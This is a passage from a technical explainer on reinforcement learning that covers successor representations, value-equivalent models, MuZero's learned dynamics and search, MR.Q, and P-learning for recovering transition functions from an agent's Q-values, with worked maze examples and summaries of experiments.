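The inverse in this formula always exists. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) proves this for a version of the table with a row and column for each state-action pair, by showing that x = γTx only when x is the zero vector. Multiplying by T averages the entries of x, which can't increase their largest absolute value, and multiplying by γ then shrinks it.

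T describes one policy, so it can still hide what individual actions do. If the agent goes left half the time, T contains a probability of 0.5 for each room, but not which door leads to which. The table with a separate row for each action solves this. Let M_a contain its rows for action a, and P_a the probabilities P(s'|s,a). Then M_a = P_a(I + γM), and so

$$P_a=M_a(I+\gamma M)^{-1}$$

Lehnert and Littman (2019), in *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, give the equivalent formula for tables that count the present state, and conclude that transition matrices and successor tables correspond one to one. To recover the transitions from a successor table, an outside observer needs to know only the policy and the discount factor, provided the agent has tried every action. Each column of M is a set of Q-values for one goal, and *Inverting the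 Bellman Equation* (2026) gives conditions under which ordinary Q-values for many goals are also enough to recover the transitions.

An exact successor representation table with a row for each action loses no information about individual transitions, although averaging over actions does lose some. Carvalho and colleagues write that the successor representation "discards information about individual transitions", which is a fair description of what the agent can look up.

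The formula works only if the table is exact, or at least consistent. After the exits swap, the successor agent's table has new rows for A and B but old rows for S. The formula then gives "probabilities" of 1 for A, 0.9 for X and −0.9 for Y after going left. An observer could see that something was wrong, but would have no valid transition function until the agent had updated the remaining rows.

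### What kind of model this is

M describes what will follow from the present state and action, so it is more than a state representation. It also contains a model, which can be recovered with the same inversion formula in every finite environment. The agent never has to carry out this inversion.

It is less clear whether M is a represented model, which requires a simple map from M to the transition function. In the four versions of the maze where no weighted sum of Q-values could identify the room on the left, one entry of M is enough, because M(S,left;A) is 1 if left leads to A and 0 if it leads to B. In other environments, a single entry may not identify the next state. If the run did not end at X and the agent stayed there forever, the entry for X after going left would be 9, while the entry for A, the true next state, would still be 1.

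Inversion gives the right answer there too, but it isn't a weighted sum, because it multiplies entries of the table together. However, the formula has no parameters to fit, so it can't learn the answer itself, as a complicated probe might. That seems a good enough reason to count an exact successor table as a represented model, although anyone who insists on linear maps could reasonably disagree.

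The successor agent uses its predictions of where it will end up, but not the one-step transition function that we can extract from them. If we change M(S,left;X) from 0.9 to 0, it goes right. But if we change M(S,left;A) from 1 to 0, so that left no longer seems to lead to room A, it still goes left, because A gives no reward. Changing the row for room A doesn't affect its choice at the start either. Either change would alter the planner's choice, because the planner looks up each step in turn. The successor agent also does no decision-time planning, since it forms no sequence of actions and calculates only one weighted sum per action.

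### Successor features

A full successor table quickly becomes impractical. With a million states and four actions, it would have four trillion entries. *Successor features* replace the separate states with a short list of properties, φ(s), and predict how much of each property the agent will encounter:

$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\phi(s_{t+1})\;\Big|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\Big]$$

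If the reward is a weighted sum of the properties, with weights w, then the Q-value is the sum of ψ with the same weights. Changing the task changes only w. Carvalho and colleagues use the example of a kitchen, where the properties record whether an apple, milk, a fork or a knife is present. The successor features for a policy that opens the fridge predict the apple and the milk, and those for a policy that opens the drawer predict the fork and the knife. If the agent needs milk, it sets the weight for milk to 1 and the others to 0, and the fridge policy gets the higher value.

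The transition function can't always be recovered from the shorter description. Suppose that in the maze we keep only two properties, one for each exit, and that both rooms lead to X. Then ψ is (0.9, 0) for both doors, so we can't tell from it which door leads to which room. The full table would still show this in the columns for A and B.

Storing several policies makes an agent less dependent on any one of them. In *generalized policy improvement*, the agent has successor features for each stored policy, uses the new weights to calculate each policy's Q-values, and takes the action with the highest value across all of them. The resulting policy is provably at least as good as every stored policy if the values are exact. In the maze with exit Z, if the agent had stored a policy that goes from B to Z, that policy's value for going right would be 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the agent would go right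 immediately. If no stored policy goes to Z, the agent makes the same mistake as before. A change in the transitions also makes the predictions wrong for every policy it affects.

### What successor features share with each family

Lehnert and Littman compare what different representations allow an agent to predict. A *value-predictive* representation retains enough about a state to predict its value under a particular policy. A *reward-predictive* one retains enough to predict the expected reward after any sequence of actions, which a planner needs.

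On the model-free side, they prove that learning successor features can be equivalent to ordinary linear value learning. If the rewards are an exact weighted sum of the input features, and both learners start from matching estimates and have the same experience, the two learners produce identical value estimates after every step. Predicting successor features therefore doesn't speed up learning on the original task, but it becomes useful when the reward weights change.

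To connect successor features to model-based learning, Lehnert and Littman add the condition that a state's features must linearly predict its successor features for every action. From these predictions one can derive matrices that give the expected next features after each action, much as inversion gives P_a from M_a. One can then multiply these matrices to predict the expected reward of any action sequence, including ones the original policy would never choose. Earlier versions of successor features don't have to meet this condition, and Lehnert and Littman classify them as value-predictive. In their comparison, these versions can handle new rewards, but not new transitions or arbitrary policies.

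They give a small example of the problem with depending on one policy. An agent acts at random, and two states have the same Q-values under that policy, so a value-predictive representation may treat them as one. But taking action b and then repeating action a earns rewards of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and so on from one state, and 0, 1, 1 and so on from the other. The best action is a in the state with the lower rewards and b in the other, so an agent that can't tell the states apart can't learn to act optimally in both.

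Lehnert and Littman also tested transfer on a simulated combination lock with three dials of five digits each. In the training lock, the right-hand dial spun at random and only the other two mattered. They compressed the lock's 125 states in two ways, by grouping states with equal Q-values under the best policy and by learning a reward-predictive representation. Then they gave each representation to a Q-learner facing a new lock, with a different winning combination and a left-hand dial that turned the other way. The learner with the reward-predictive representation learned almost as fast as one with a hand-made representation that ignored the random dial. The learner with the Q-value representation learned more slowly than one with no compression, and did not find the best policy. The comparison did not include successor features, so it is evidence against them only to the extent that they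 are tied to one policy's values in the same way.

The reward-predictive representation also had limits. It did worse than no compression on another lock, where the middle dial spun at random and the reward depended on the right-hand dial, because it had learned to leave out the right-hand digit.

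## MuZero and models that only need to predict value

The compressed combination lock lost its right-hand digit because that digit had never affected the reward during training. Some model-based agents leave out information by design. They plan with a learned model, but training only requires the model to give the right values, so it can be wrong about where actions lead. The successor agent, by contrast, has the exact transitions in its table but never looks them up.

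### Models that give the same values

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors matter if an agent uses its model only to calculate values. Such an agent repeatedly applies the Bellman equation as an update. It starts with a function v, which assigns a number to every state, and calculates a new number for each state under a policy π:

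$$(\mathcal{T}_\pi v)(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\Big]$$

Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies and a set of functions if this update gives the same result with either model for every policy and function in those sets. The models may differ in any other way.

Suppose both exits of the maze give a reward of 1. Each room is then worth 1, and each door is worth 0.9. Now take a false model in which both doors lead to room A. It also values each door at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so it is value equivalent to the real maze for every policy and for the correct state values, and an agent that plans with it loses no reward. In *VPFlow* (2026), a planning method built on this principle, a predicted state only has to lie on the right level set of the value function, which is the set of all states with the same value. Rooms A and B lie on the same level set, so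 the model can predict one in place of the other.

The error matters once X stops paying. As in the earlier tests, we put each agent in room A, let it walk on to X, and return it to the start:

| Agent | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner | 0.9 | 0.9 | either |
| Planner with the false model | 0 | 0 | either |
| Successor agent | 0 | 0.9 | right |
| Planner with the true model | 0 | 0.9 | right |

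In the false model, both doors lead to a room that is now worthless, so the planner values them equally, even though in reality one still leads to a reward. The successor agent, which does no planning, correctly prefers that door.

### How more policies and functions narrow the choice

The false model is acceptable only because no function in the set distinguishes the two rooms. If we add a function that is 1 in room A and 0 everywhere else, the true model gives 0.9 × 0 = 0 for going right and the false one gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the two are no longer value equivalent.

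In general, each new function adds a linear equation that the model's probabilities have to satisfy. A function that is a weighted sum of earlier ones adds nothing. The policies matter too, because a policy that picks each door half the time constrains only the average over the two doors. For an environment with N states, K actions and known rewards, Grimm and colleagues prove that m independent policies and k independent functions leave a set of transition functions whose dimension is at most

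$$N(NK-mk)$$

The dimension is roughly the number of probabilities that can still vary freely. With five states, two actions and two independent policies, it is at most 40 for one function, 20 for three and 0 for five. At 0, only the true model remains, or no model if the agent's network is too small to represent the true one.

A small network can't capture everything about its environment, so it helps not to require an exact model. Models are usually trained to make the observed transitions as probable as possible. Grimm and colleagues prove that this training can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the network could represent one.

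Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, simplified the requirement. Repeating the Bellman update for one policy leads to that policy's state values, whatever the starting function. They therefore call a model *properly* value equivalent for a set of policies if each of those policies has the same state values in the model as in the environment. This definition no longer requires choosing any functions, and several models can satisfy it even when the set contains every possible policy. The false model of the equal-reward maze satisfies it, since all policies have the same values there.

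Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model is properly value equivalent for all deterministic policies, an optimal policy in the model is also optimal in the environment. Leaving out a single deterministic policy can break the guarantee, because that policy might be the only optimal one. They trained such a model on a four-room grid world and simulated the optimal policy in it. The simulated agent often moved diagonally, which the real environment does not allow, but the errors balanced out and the values were still correct.

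The guarantee holds for one reward function. Correct values for enough different goals can remove the ambiguity, as in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*.

### How MuZero works

MuZero is the best-known agent whose model only has to predict quantities such as value. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it at DeepMind as a successor to AlphaZero that does not need the rules of the game. It has three learned functions:

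$$s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t)\qquad (r^k,s^k)=g(s^{k-1},a^k)\qquad (p^k,v^k)=f(s^k)$$

The encoder h turns recent observations into a list of numbers called the hidden state. For Atari games, its input is the last 32 screen images and the last 32 actions. The dynamics function g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and outputs a predicted reward and the next hidden state. Applying g again to its own output predicts another step without a new observation. The prediction function f takes any hidden state and outputs a probability for each action and an estimate of the value.

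For training, the program picks a recorded stretch of play and encodes the position at its start. It then runs g for five steps on the actions that the agent really took, and compares the outputs at each step with what followed. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, the loss has three parts:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\Big[\ell^r(u_{t+k},r^k)+\ell^v(z_{t+k},v^k)+\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},p^k)\Big]$$

The first part compares the predicted reward with the actual reward u. The second compares the predicted value with a target z. In board games, z is the final result. In Atari games, it is the rewards over the next few steps plus a value estimate for the position after them. The third part compares the predicted action probabilities with π, the probabilities that MuZero's search produced at that point in the game.

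None of these terms compares the predicted hidden state with the encoding of what the agent later saw, and none requires the network to reconstruct the screen. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the hidden state "has no semantics of environment state attached to it". In the equal-reward maze, a dynamics function that outputs the same hidden state for both doors would fit all the training targets.

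Before each move, MuZero uses these functions in a Monte Carlo tree search that starts from the encoded current position. At each node, a simulation follows the action with the highest score:

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Q is the action's average return in the search so far, rescaled to between 0 and 1. N is the number of times the search has tried an action, and c is about 1.25 in small searches. P is the *policy prior*, the probability that f assigns to the action. When a simulation reaches an untried action, g predicts the reward and the next hidden state, and f estimates that state's value. MuZero uses the predicted reward and value to update the averages along the path back to the root. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari games, it chooses among the root actions, favouring those the search has tried most often.

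The prior strongly influences which actions the search tries. After 50 simulations, an untried action with a prior of 0.5 gets a bonus of about 4.4, while one with a prior of 0.01 gets about 0.09. The search will almost certainly try the first and probably never try the second.

This is decision-time planning, but MuZero predicts consequences as rewards and values, and its intermediate states need not correspond to anything in the game. MuZero checks which moves are legal only at the root of the search tree. Deeper in the tree, the search can include illegal moves or continue past the end of the game, although the network soon learns to give illegal moves a low probability.

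MuZero nevertheless matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Its median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier model-free agent.

### How accurate MuZero's predictions are

Training a model with a value-based loss does not ensure that it is value equivalent. Grimm and colleagues show that a low simplified MuZero loss implies a low error in proper value equivalence, but only for the agent's current policy. Their guarantee of optimal planning requires proper value equivalence for all deterministic policies.

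In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart (Cart Pole), 30 to land a simulated spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then gave each agent's learned model a sequence of actions and compared the discounted reward it predicted with the reward the same actions earned in the real environment.

For the agents' own behaviour, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily at longer ones, even within the five or ten steps used in training. The models were therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their data. He and colleagues also tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two tasks. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the error tended to be.

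This limits how much an agent can improve by planning, because a better policy will often take actions that the current one avoids. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training made large errors when predicting the value of policies that the same agents learned later. If a model underestimates the value of a good policy, searching longer with that model will not find the policy.

He and colleagues tested what the model contributes to planning by replacing the value estimates at the ends of the search tree with random continuations inside the model. They ran this search both with the learned policy prior and with equal priors for all actions. With equal priors, search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked somewhat in Cart Pole, but much less well than the same search with the true dynamics. With the learned prior, enough search did better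 than following the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout.

AlphaZero's prior mainly saves time by directing the search to promising moves. In MuZero it also keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. In Cart Pole, He and colleagues confirmed that the simulated paths had smaller errors with the prior than without it. They speculate that the model may help mostly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies, much as in networks that plan without a dynamics component.

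### How much the search contributes

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, removed MuZero's search from different parts of the process. They used eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a 9×9 board. The scores below are medians, on a scale where an untrained network scores 0 and the full MuZero scores 100:

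| Where the agent uses full search | Score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere (one step of lookahead to produce training targets) | 46.7 |
| Only to produce training targets | 68.5 |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both during training, but not afterwards | 90.3 |
| For both during training, and to choose actions afterwards | 100 |

Most of the benefit came from searching during training. The search finds better actions than the prior alone, and the network learns to choose those actions without searching. After training, only 9×9 Go and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part pendulum, benefited strongly from further search. Looking two steps ahead during training was often enough and gave reasonable results even in Go.

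Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar pattern. In Go, their agent kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those in training. In Atari, the gains were small and stopped at about 100 simulations, and the agent already played well when it followed its policy prior without searching.

The model's inaccuracy only partly explains why search helps so little. Hamrick and colleagues also tried breadth-first search, which examines all actions in turn without using the prior. Performance collapsed even when they replaced the learned model with the real simulator. This search relied heavily on value estimates, which were poor for positions that the agent rarely reached. Poor value estimates can't explain the failures that He and colleagues observed, because they had removed those estimates from the search.

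Planning also did little to help agents in unfamiliar surroundings. When Hamrick and colleagues put trained agents in new mazes in a simplified version of Ms. Pac-Man, a moderate amount of search in the learned model helped very slightly, and more search made the agents perform worse.

A MuZero agent that acts without search encodes the screen and picks an action from the prior. It never calls its dynamics function, so its choices don't depend on the model, just as Dyna's choices depend only on its Q-table. Yet on most of these tasks, it would be hard to tell by watching an agent play whether it was using search.

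### Value-aware models since 2024

These experiments tested MuZero in roughly its original form. Many later systems add a loss term that compares the predicted hidden state with the encoding of the next real observation. This gives the model something to learn from while its value estimates are still poor, which helps when rewards are rare.

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero with a decoder that reconstructs the board or screen from the hidden state. In 9×9 Go and Gomoku, the decoded predictions were accurate for a few steps but blurred by step 20. In three Atari games, small moving objects such as the ball in Pong became blurred or wrong sooner. Because the decoder was part of the training, we can't infer that the original loss alone would produce hidden states that contain the board. The agents played about as well with the decoder as without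 it. Hamrick and colleagues had also found that training MuZero to predict observations made its model slightly more accurate but left their overall results unchanged.

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan et al., 2025) proves that losses like MuZero's can also be lower for a wrong model than for a correct one if the models make random predictions. Suppose a door leads to a room worth 10 or a room worth 0, with equal probability. A perfect model predicts each room half the time, so its prediction matches the actual room half the time. The squared difference in value is 0 when they match and 100 when they don't, which averages 50. A model that always predicts a non-existent room worth 5 has a squared difference of 25 every time, so its loss is lower.

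Both models give the correct average value of 5, so a good value-equivalent loss should treat them equally. Voelcker and colleagues achieve this by subtracting the variance of the model's own value predictions from the loss. In the example, that variance is 25 for the perfect model and 0 for the other, so both losses end up at 25. The original MuZero avoids the problem because its dynamics function is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic model can give the correct average values one step ahead even in a random environment, although it predicts only one next state where several are possible.

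The uncorrected loss can also distort the value estimates. If it trains them through a perfect stochastic model, it sometimes compares a predicted visit to the good room with a real visit to the bad one. The estimates for both rooms then move towards 5, and the agent can no longer tell which room is better.

Two experiments from 2026 test whether predicting rewards and values well is enough for planning. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) used a small grid world in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve numbers describing the state, such as a colour and the positions of two drifting objects, had no effect on the task. Two models had almost the same total prediction error, 0.151 and 0.152. The planner succeeded 97% of the time with the first, whose errors were all in the irrelevant numbers, and 37% with the second, whose errors affected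 the key, the door and the agent's position. This supports the idea behind value equivalence. But which numbers are irrelevant depends on the task. In a second task, the colour determined which of two goals was safe, so errors in the colour mattered.

Vakalis (2026), in *Operator-on-F complements value-equivalence*, examined five sizes of TD-MPC2, a system for controlling simulated robots, on a cheetah-running task. All five predicted rewards with small errors, between 0.028 and 0.091, but their errors in predicting hidden states ranged from 0.28 to 2.62. The model with the largest hidden-state error earned a return of only 0.9, compared with 91.5 for the best model. A check of reward predictions alone could easily have missed this failure. The failure is weaker evidence against value equivalence itself, because the same model also had by far the largest error in its value predictions. The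 result also comes from one task and five models, and the failed model, a large one, planned competently on several other tasks.

### A model-free agent that predicts the next state

MR.Q has a component that predicts what actions lead to, but its designers call it model-free. Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, wanted the advantages of learning a model without the computation needed to plan with one. One encoder turns the state into a list of numbers, and a second combines that list with an action. A linear map then uses the result to predict the reward, whether the run will end, and the encoding of the next state. During training, the program chains these predictions over a few steps and compares them with what happened.

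The predictions serve only to train the encoders. A value network learns from real transitions by a method similar to Q-learning, and a policy network learns to choose actions with high values. Both take the encoders' output as input. MR.Q never simulates experience or searches. To act, it encodes the current state and runs the policy network, so deleting the predictor after training would not change its choices.

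Fujimoto and colleagues tested MR.Q on 118 environments with the same settings. It had the highest average score on both sets of tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated robots. On Atari it scored below DreamerV3, a model-based agent with 40 times as many parameters, but above DQN, Rainbow and PPO. When they trained the encoders on the value loss alone, without the predictions, performance fell on all four benchmarks. On Atari, the average score fell by 0.78, where 1 is the difference between random and human play.

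They suggest that the representation may be the most valuable part of model-based learning, even in agents that do plan. Their results are good evidence that an agent can do well on these benchmarks without planning. They also acknowledge that search may reliably help only in more complex settings, and Go is an obvious candidate.

MR.Q's training constrains its predictions more than MuZero's original loss does. If the encoder distinguishes room A from room B, MR.Q has to predict the right room after each door, while MuZero's dynamics function can mix them up as long as the rewards, values and policies match. But MR.Q's encoder may give both rooms the same encoding. In the equal-reward maze, the rooms have the same reward and the same ending, so the training doesn't require the encoder to distinguish them.

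### What "model-based" guarantees

The usual labels correspond poorly to what these agents predict and when they use the predictions:

| Agent | Usual label | Training compares predicted and real next states | Predictions used to choose actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | model-free | no predictions | no |
| Dyna | model-based | yes, by recording them | no |
| MuZero | model-based | no | yes |
| MuZero without search after training | model-based | no | no |
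| MR.Q | model-free | yes, as encodings | no |

Dyna and MR.Q have the same entries in the last two columns but different labels. Dyna learns its values from simulated steps, while MR.Q uses its predictions only to shape the encoders. By convention, "model-based" means that the algorithm uses predictions for planning or for simulated experience. The label does not imply that the predicted states match real ones, that the predictions hold for actions the agent rarely takes, or that the finished agent looks ahead before it acts. In the equal-reward maze, for example, a planner can score perfectly even if its model predicts the wrong room behind the right-hand door. The error would not show up in its scores until one of the exits stopped giving a reward.

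## Recovering the environment's dynamics from an agent's value estimates

In the equal-reward maze, we can't work out which door leads to which room from a Q-learner's values, because both doors have a value of 0.9 whichever room they lead to. Training the same agent on a second reward can provide the missing information. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) worked out how many rewards are needed to determine the whole transition function from an agent's Q-values, and built a procedure that extracts it.

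### What a single goal leaves open

In a maze with deterministic moves and one goal, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, arriving in a state is worth at most γ^d. Here γ is the discount factor and d is the number of steps from that state to the goal. If γ is 0.9, arriving at the goal is worth 1, arriving one step away is worth 0.9, and arriving two steps away is worth 0.81. An action's Q-value therefore gives the distance to the goal from the state the action leads to, but doesn't identify that state. On an open grid, up to eight squares are two steps from the goal, so a Q-value of 0.81 leaves up to eight candidates.

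Adamczyk (2025), in *Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions*, had already tried to recover transitions from a single reward by rearranging the Bellman equation. If each action has only one outcome, the value of the next state is

$$V(s')=\frac{Q(s,a)-r}{\gamma}$$

In the original maze, this comparison let an outsider infer that left leads to A. In the equal-reward maze, it gives 0.9/0.9 = 1, which is the value of both rooms. The method works only if different states have different values, and Letcher and colleagues note that the precise condition Adamczyk needs rarely holds in practice.

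### Adding a second goal

A *goal-conditioned* agent learns Q-values for several reward functions, which researchers call goals. It takes the current goal as an extra input, so its Q-values have the form Q(s,a,g). For each goal g, define the value of arriving in a state s' as the reward there plus the discounted value of what follows:

$$M(s',g)=r(s',g)+\gamma V(s',g)$$

This M is not the successor table, although both usually go by the same letter. In the equal-reward maze, let the first goal pay 1 at both exits and the second pay 1 only at X. The arrival values are then:

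| Goal | S | A | B | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at X and Y | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 at X only | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The agent's Q-value for going left is 0.9 for both goals. Only the column for room A has these two numbers, so left leads to A. The Q-values for going right are 0.9 for the first goal and 0 for the second, which match only room B's column, so right leads to B. The same comparison shows that A leads to X and B leads to Y, which completes the transition table. Letcher and colleagues call this *column matching*.

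Column matching assumes that each action has one certain outcome. If outcomes can be random, the Q-value is an average of arrival values:

$$Q(s,a,g)=\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,M(s',g)$$

There is one such equation for each goal. Written together, with a row of M for each goal and a column for each state, they form the linear system

$$M\,P(s,a)=Q(s,a)$$

where P(s,a) lists the unknown probabilities of all next states. Two goals are too few to solve it for five states. A door that led back to S with probability 10/19 and straight to X with probability 9/19 would have Q-values of 0.9 and 0.9, just like a door to room A. With five goals whose rows are independent, only one solution remains.

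Prior knowledge reduces the number of goals we need. If we know that the left door leads either to A or to B, the second goal is enough. A Q-value of 0.72 for that goal would mean that the door leads to A with probability 0.72/0.9 = 0.8.

### P-learning

Q-learning adjusts Q-values until they are consistent with the environment's transitions. Letcher and colleagues reverse this in *P-learning*, which keeps the Q-values fixed and adjusts a candidate transition function until it is consistent with them. The procedure needs the agent's Q-values, its policy for each goal, the reward functions and the discount factor. It takes no steps in the environment. In its simplest form, the update is

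$$P_{n+1}(s,a)=P_n(s,a)-\alpha\,M^{\top}\big(MP_n(s,a)-Q(s,a)\big)$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the Q-values that the candidate implies and the agent's own. The step size α controls how far the candidate moves to reduce this difference.

In the left-door example, A and B are the only possible outcomes, and the initial guess is 0.5 for each. With only the first goal, this guess implies a Q-value of 0.9, which is already correct, so the update never changes the guess. A guess that the door certainly leads to B would also stay unchanged. With both goals and a step size of 0.5, the estimates for A and B go from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.70 and 0.50, then to 0.74 and 0.42, and converge to 1 and 0.

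Letcher and colleagues prove that if the step size is small enough, the candidate always settles at

$$P_\infty(s,a)=P_0(s,a)+M^{+}\big(Q(s,a)-MP_0(s,a)\big)$$

Here P₀ is the initial guess, and the bracket is the difference between the agent's Q-values and those the guess implies. M⁺ is the *pseudo-inverse* of M, which gives a least-squares solution when M has no ordinary inverse. Multiplying the difference by M⁺ gives the smallest correction to P₀ that removes as much of the difference as possible. If the goals determine the transitions completely, the result is the same for any initial guess. Otherwise, the result keeps the initial guess for whatever the Q-values don't determine.

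The estimates in the example add up to more than 1 partway through the updates. When there are too few goals, even the final result may not be a valid set of probabilities. A variant of P-learning prevents this by moving the estimate to the nearest valid set after each update. For large or continuous environments, Letcher and colleagues train a neural network as the candidate model. If outcomes are certain, the network outputs a next state, and training adjusts the network until the arrival values of that state match the Q-values for all goals.

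### How many goals are enough

In environments with finitely many states, the number of goals that suffices depends on how random the outcomes are:

| Possible outcomes of an action | Goals that suffice for almost all rewards |
|---|---|
| One certain outcome | 1 |
| At most N, and we know which | N − 1 |
| At most N, but we don't know which | 2N − 1 |
| Any state | as many as there are states |

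"Almost all" means that the result holds with probability 1 if the rewards are drawn at random from a continuous distribution. A goal that gives a reward of 1 in one place and 0 elsewhere is not drawn this way, and the distance example shows that it may not determine the transitions. Adding a little noise to the rewards solves this. If exit X gives a reward of 1.01 instead of 1, arriving in A has value 0.909 and arriving in B has value 0.9, so a single goal is enough to distinguish the rooms.

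Such a small difference is useful only if the Q-values are accurate. Let Δ be the smallest difference between two columns of M, added up over the goals, and let ε be the largest error in the Q-values for any state and action, added up in the same way. With m actions, column matching recovers every transition if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\Delta}{2(1+\gamma m)}$$

The theorem in the main text of *Inverting the Bellman Equation* has the factor 1 + γm in the numerator, but this seems to be a misprint. The proof and an earlier draft both have it in the denominator. The printed version would also contradict a companion result that no method can succeed in every environment once ε reaches Δ/2. In the maze with two goals, Δ is 0.1, so the method works with errors up to about 0.018. With the single goal that gives a reward of 1.01 at X, Δ is 0.009 and the limit is only about 0.0016.

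With random outcomes, the recovered probabilities get worse gradually as the Q-values do:

$$\|\hat P(s,a)-P(s,a)\|_1\le\|M^{+}\|_1\,(1+\gamma m)\,\varepsilon$$

The left-hand side adds up the errors in all the probabilities for one action. The norm of M⁺ becomes large when the goals are nearly redundant, and small errors in the Q-values can then cause large errors in the model. The bound is much tighter if there is a goal for each state and the agent follows the same policy whatever the goal. In this case, the bound is 4ε/(1 − 2ε) for ε below one half, so an error of 0.01 in the Q-values causes a total error of at most about 0.04. M is then a successor table that also counts the present state, and solving the system means inverting it.

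If the policy depends on the goal, recovering the dynamics can occasionally fail even with a goal for every state. Letcher and colleagues construct an example with three states in which M has an inverse at every discount factor except exactly 1/√2.

An agent with one reward function generally can't make up for the missing goals by learning values for many policies or discount factors. Suppose a door leads to one of three exits, which give rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The average reward is 1 whether the door leads to each exit a third of the time or always leads to the exit with reward 1. Under any policy and discount factor, the door's Q-value depends only on that average, so it is the same in both cases. Letcher and colleagues prove that such environments exist for any single reward function and any number of states from four upwards.

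Continuous environments have infinitely many states, and most guarantees for them require goals that cover the whole space or a region of it. But in a space with d dimensions, 2d + 1 bell-shaped rewards are almost always enough to recover the dynamics if the environment is deterministic, the policy is the same for every goal, and the values vary smoothly enough.

### Grid worlds, a robot arm and a car

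Letcher and colleagues tested the method on agents trained with PQN, a simplified form of deep Q-learning. The first environment was FourRooms, a grid with 68 open cells and four directions of movement. They extracted a transition function from each agent, used it to plan for new test tasks, and ran the resulting policy in the real grid. Some of the tasks had cells that ended the run without a reward.

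| Version of FourRooms | Training goals | Policy planned in the extracted model |
|---|---|---|
| Every move has a certain outcome | 1 | optimal |
| Wind turns half of all moves left or right | 4 | within about 1% of optimal |
| Four cells teleport the agent to a random cell of the opposite room | 20 | within about 0.1% of optimal |

The first two results are what the theory predicts. The third is better than the theorem's guarantee, which would require 68 goals. Most moves in that version are still deterministic, which probably makes the transitions easier to determine. But recovery can require more goals. *Extracting World Models From Q-values*, a poster on an earlier version of the work, reports exact recovery in a 68-cell grid with 40 goals. With 35, the agent's plans were suboptimal, and with 30 they were dangerous.

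The second environment was Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The agent learned to bring the arm's fingertip to within 0.2 units of four target points, each 1 unit from the centre. Its Q-values were inaccurate, with a normalised squared error of 0.57. The extracted model nevertheless predicted the joints' angles and velocities with an error of only 1.2 × 10⁻⁴.

This is possible because P-learning depends on how the Q-values relate to one another, and some errors cancel. Suppose all the values in the original maze are 10% too low, so that going left at the start is worth 8.1 instead of 9 and leaving room A is worth 9 instead of 10. Arriving in A then appears to be worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which still matches the value of going left.

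Letcher and colleagues then trained three new policies entirely inside the extracted model. One had to reach a point twice as far away as the training targets, another a particular pair of joint angles, and the third a particular pair of joint velocities. All three were close to optimal on the real arm. The velocity result is the most surprising, because none of the original rewards depended on velocity. But the arm's current velocity affects where its fingertip will be later, so accurate value estimates for reaching a position have to take velocity into account.

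They also trained networks of 42 different sizes on Reacher, ten times each. The networks that earned more reward yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between return and model error. This is close to a perfect ordering, although a rank correlation does not measure how large the differences are.

The last environment was MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Letcher and colleagues extracted a model from an agent trained on four target positions. Its error was 6.7 × 10⁻³, and planning in it also worked for new goals, such as reaching the top without exceeding a speed limit. They then trained a second agent on four target velocities and extracted its model too. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics.

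### How much the extraction procedure contributes

Part of this accuracy may come from the extraction procedure rather than the agent. In Reacher and MountainCar, the candidate model outputs the current state plus a correction that starts close to zero, so before P-learning begins, it predicts that the state will barely change.

That is a good guess when time steps are short. In MountainCar, the car moves by at most 0.07 per step on a track 1.8 long. Errors are usually normalised so that always predicting the average scores 1. Predicting no change would then score about 0.006 on evenly spread states, roughly the same as the extracted model. If Letcher and colleagues normalised errors this way, the low error in MountainCar is no evidence that the agent's values contributed anything.

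The convergence theorem is another reason for caution. In the simple form of P-learning, anything the Q-values don't determine stays at the initial guess. The Reacher agent had four goals, but the general guarantee for rewards of this kind requires infinitely many. Some of what the Q-values didn't determine may have come from a sensible initial guess and the network's tendency to learn smooth functions.

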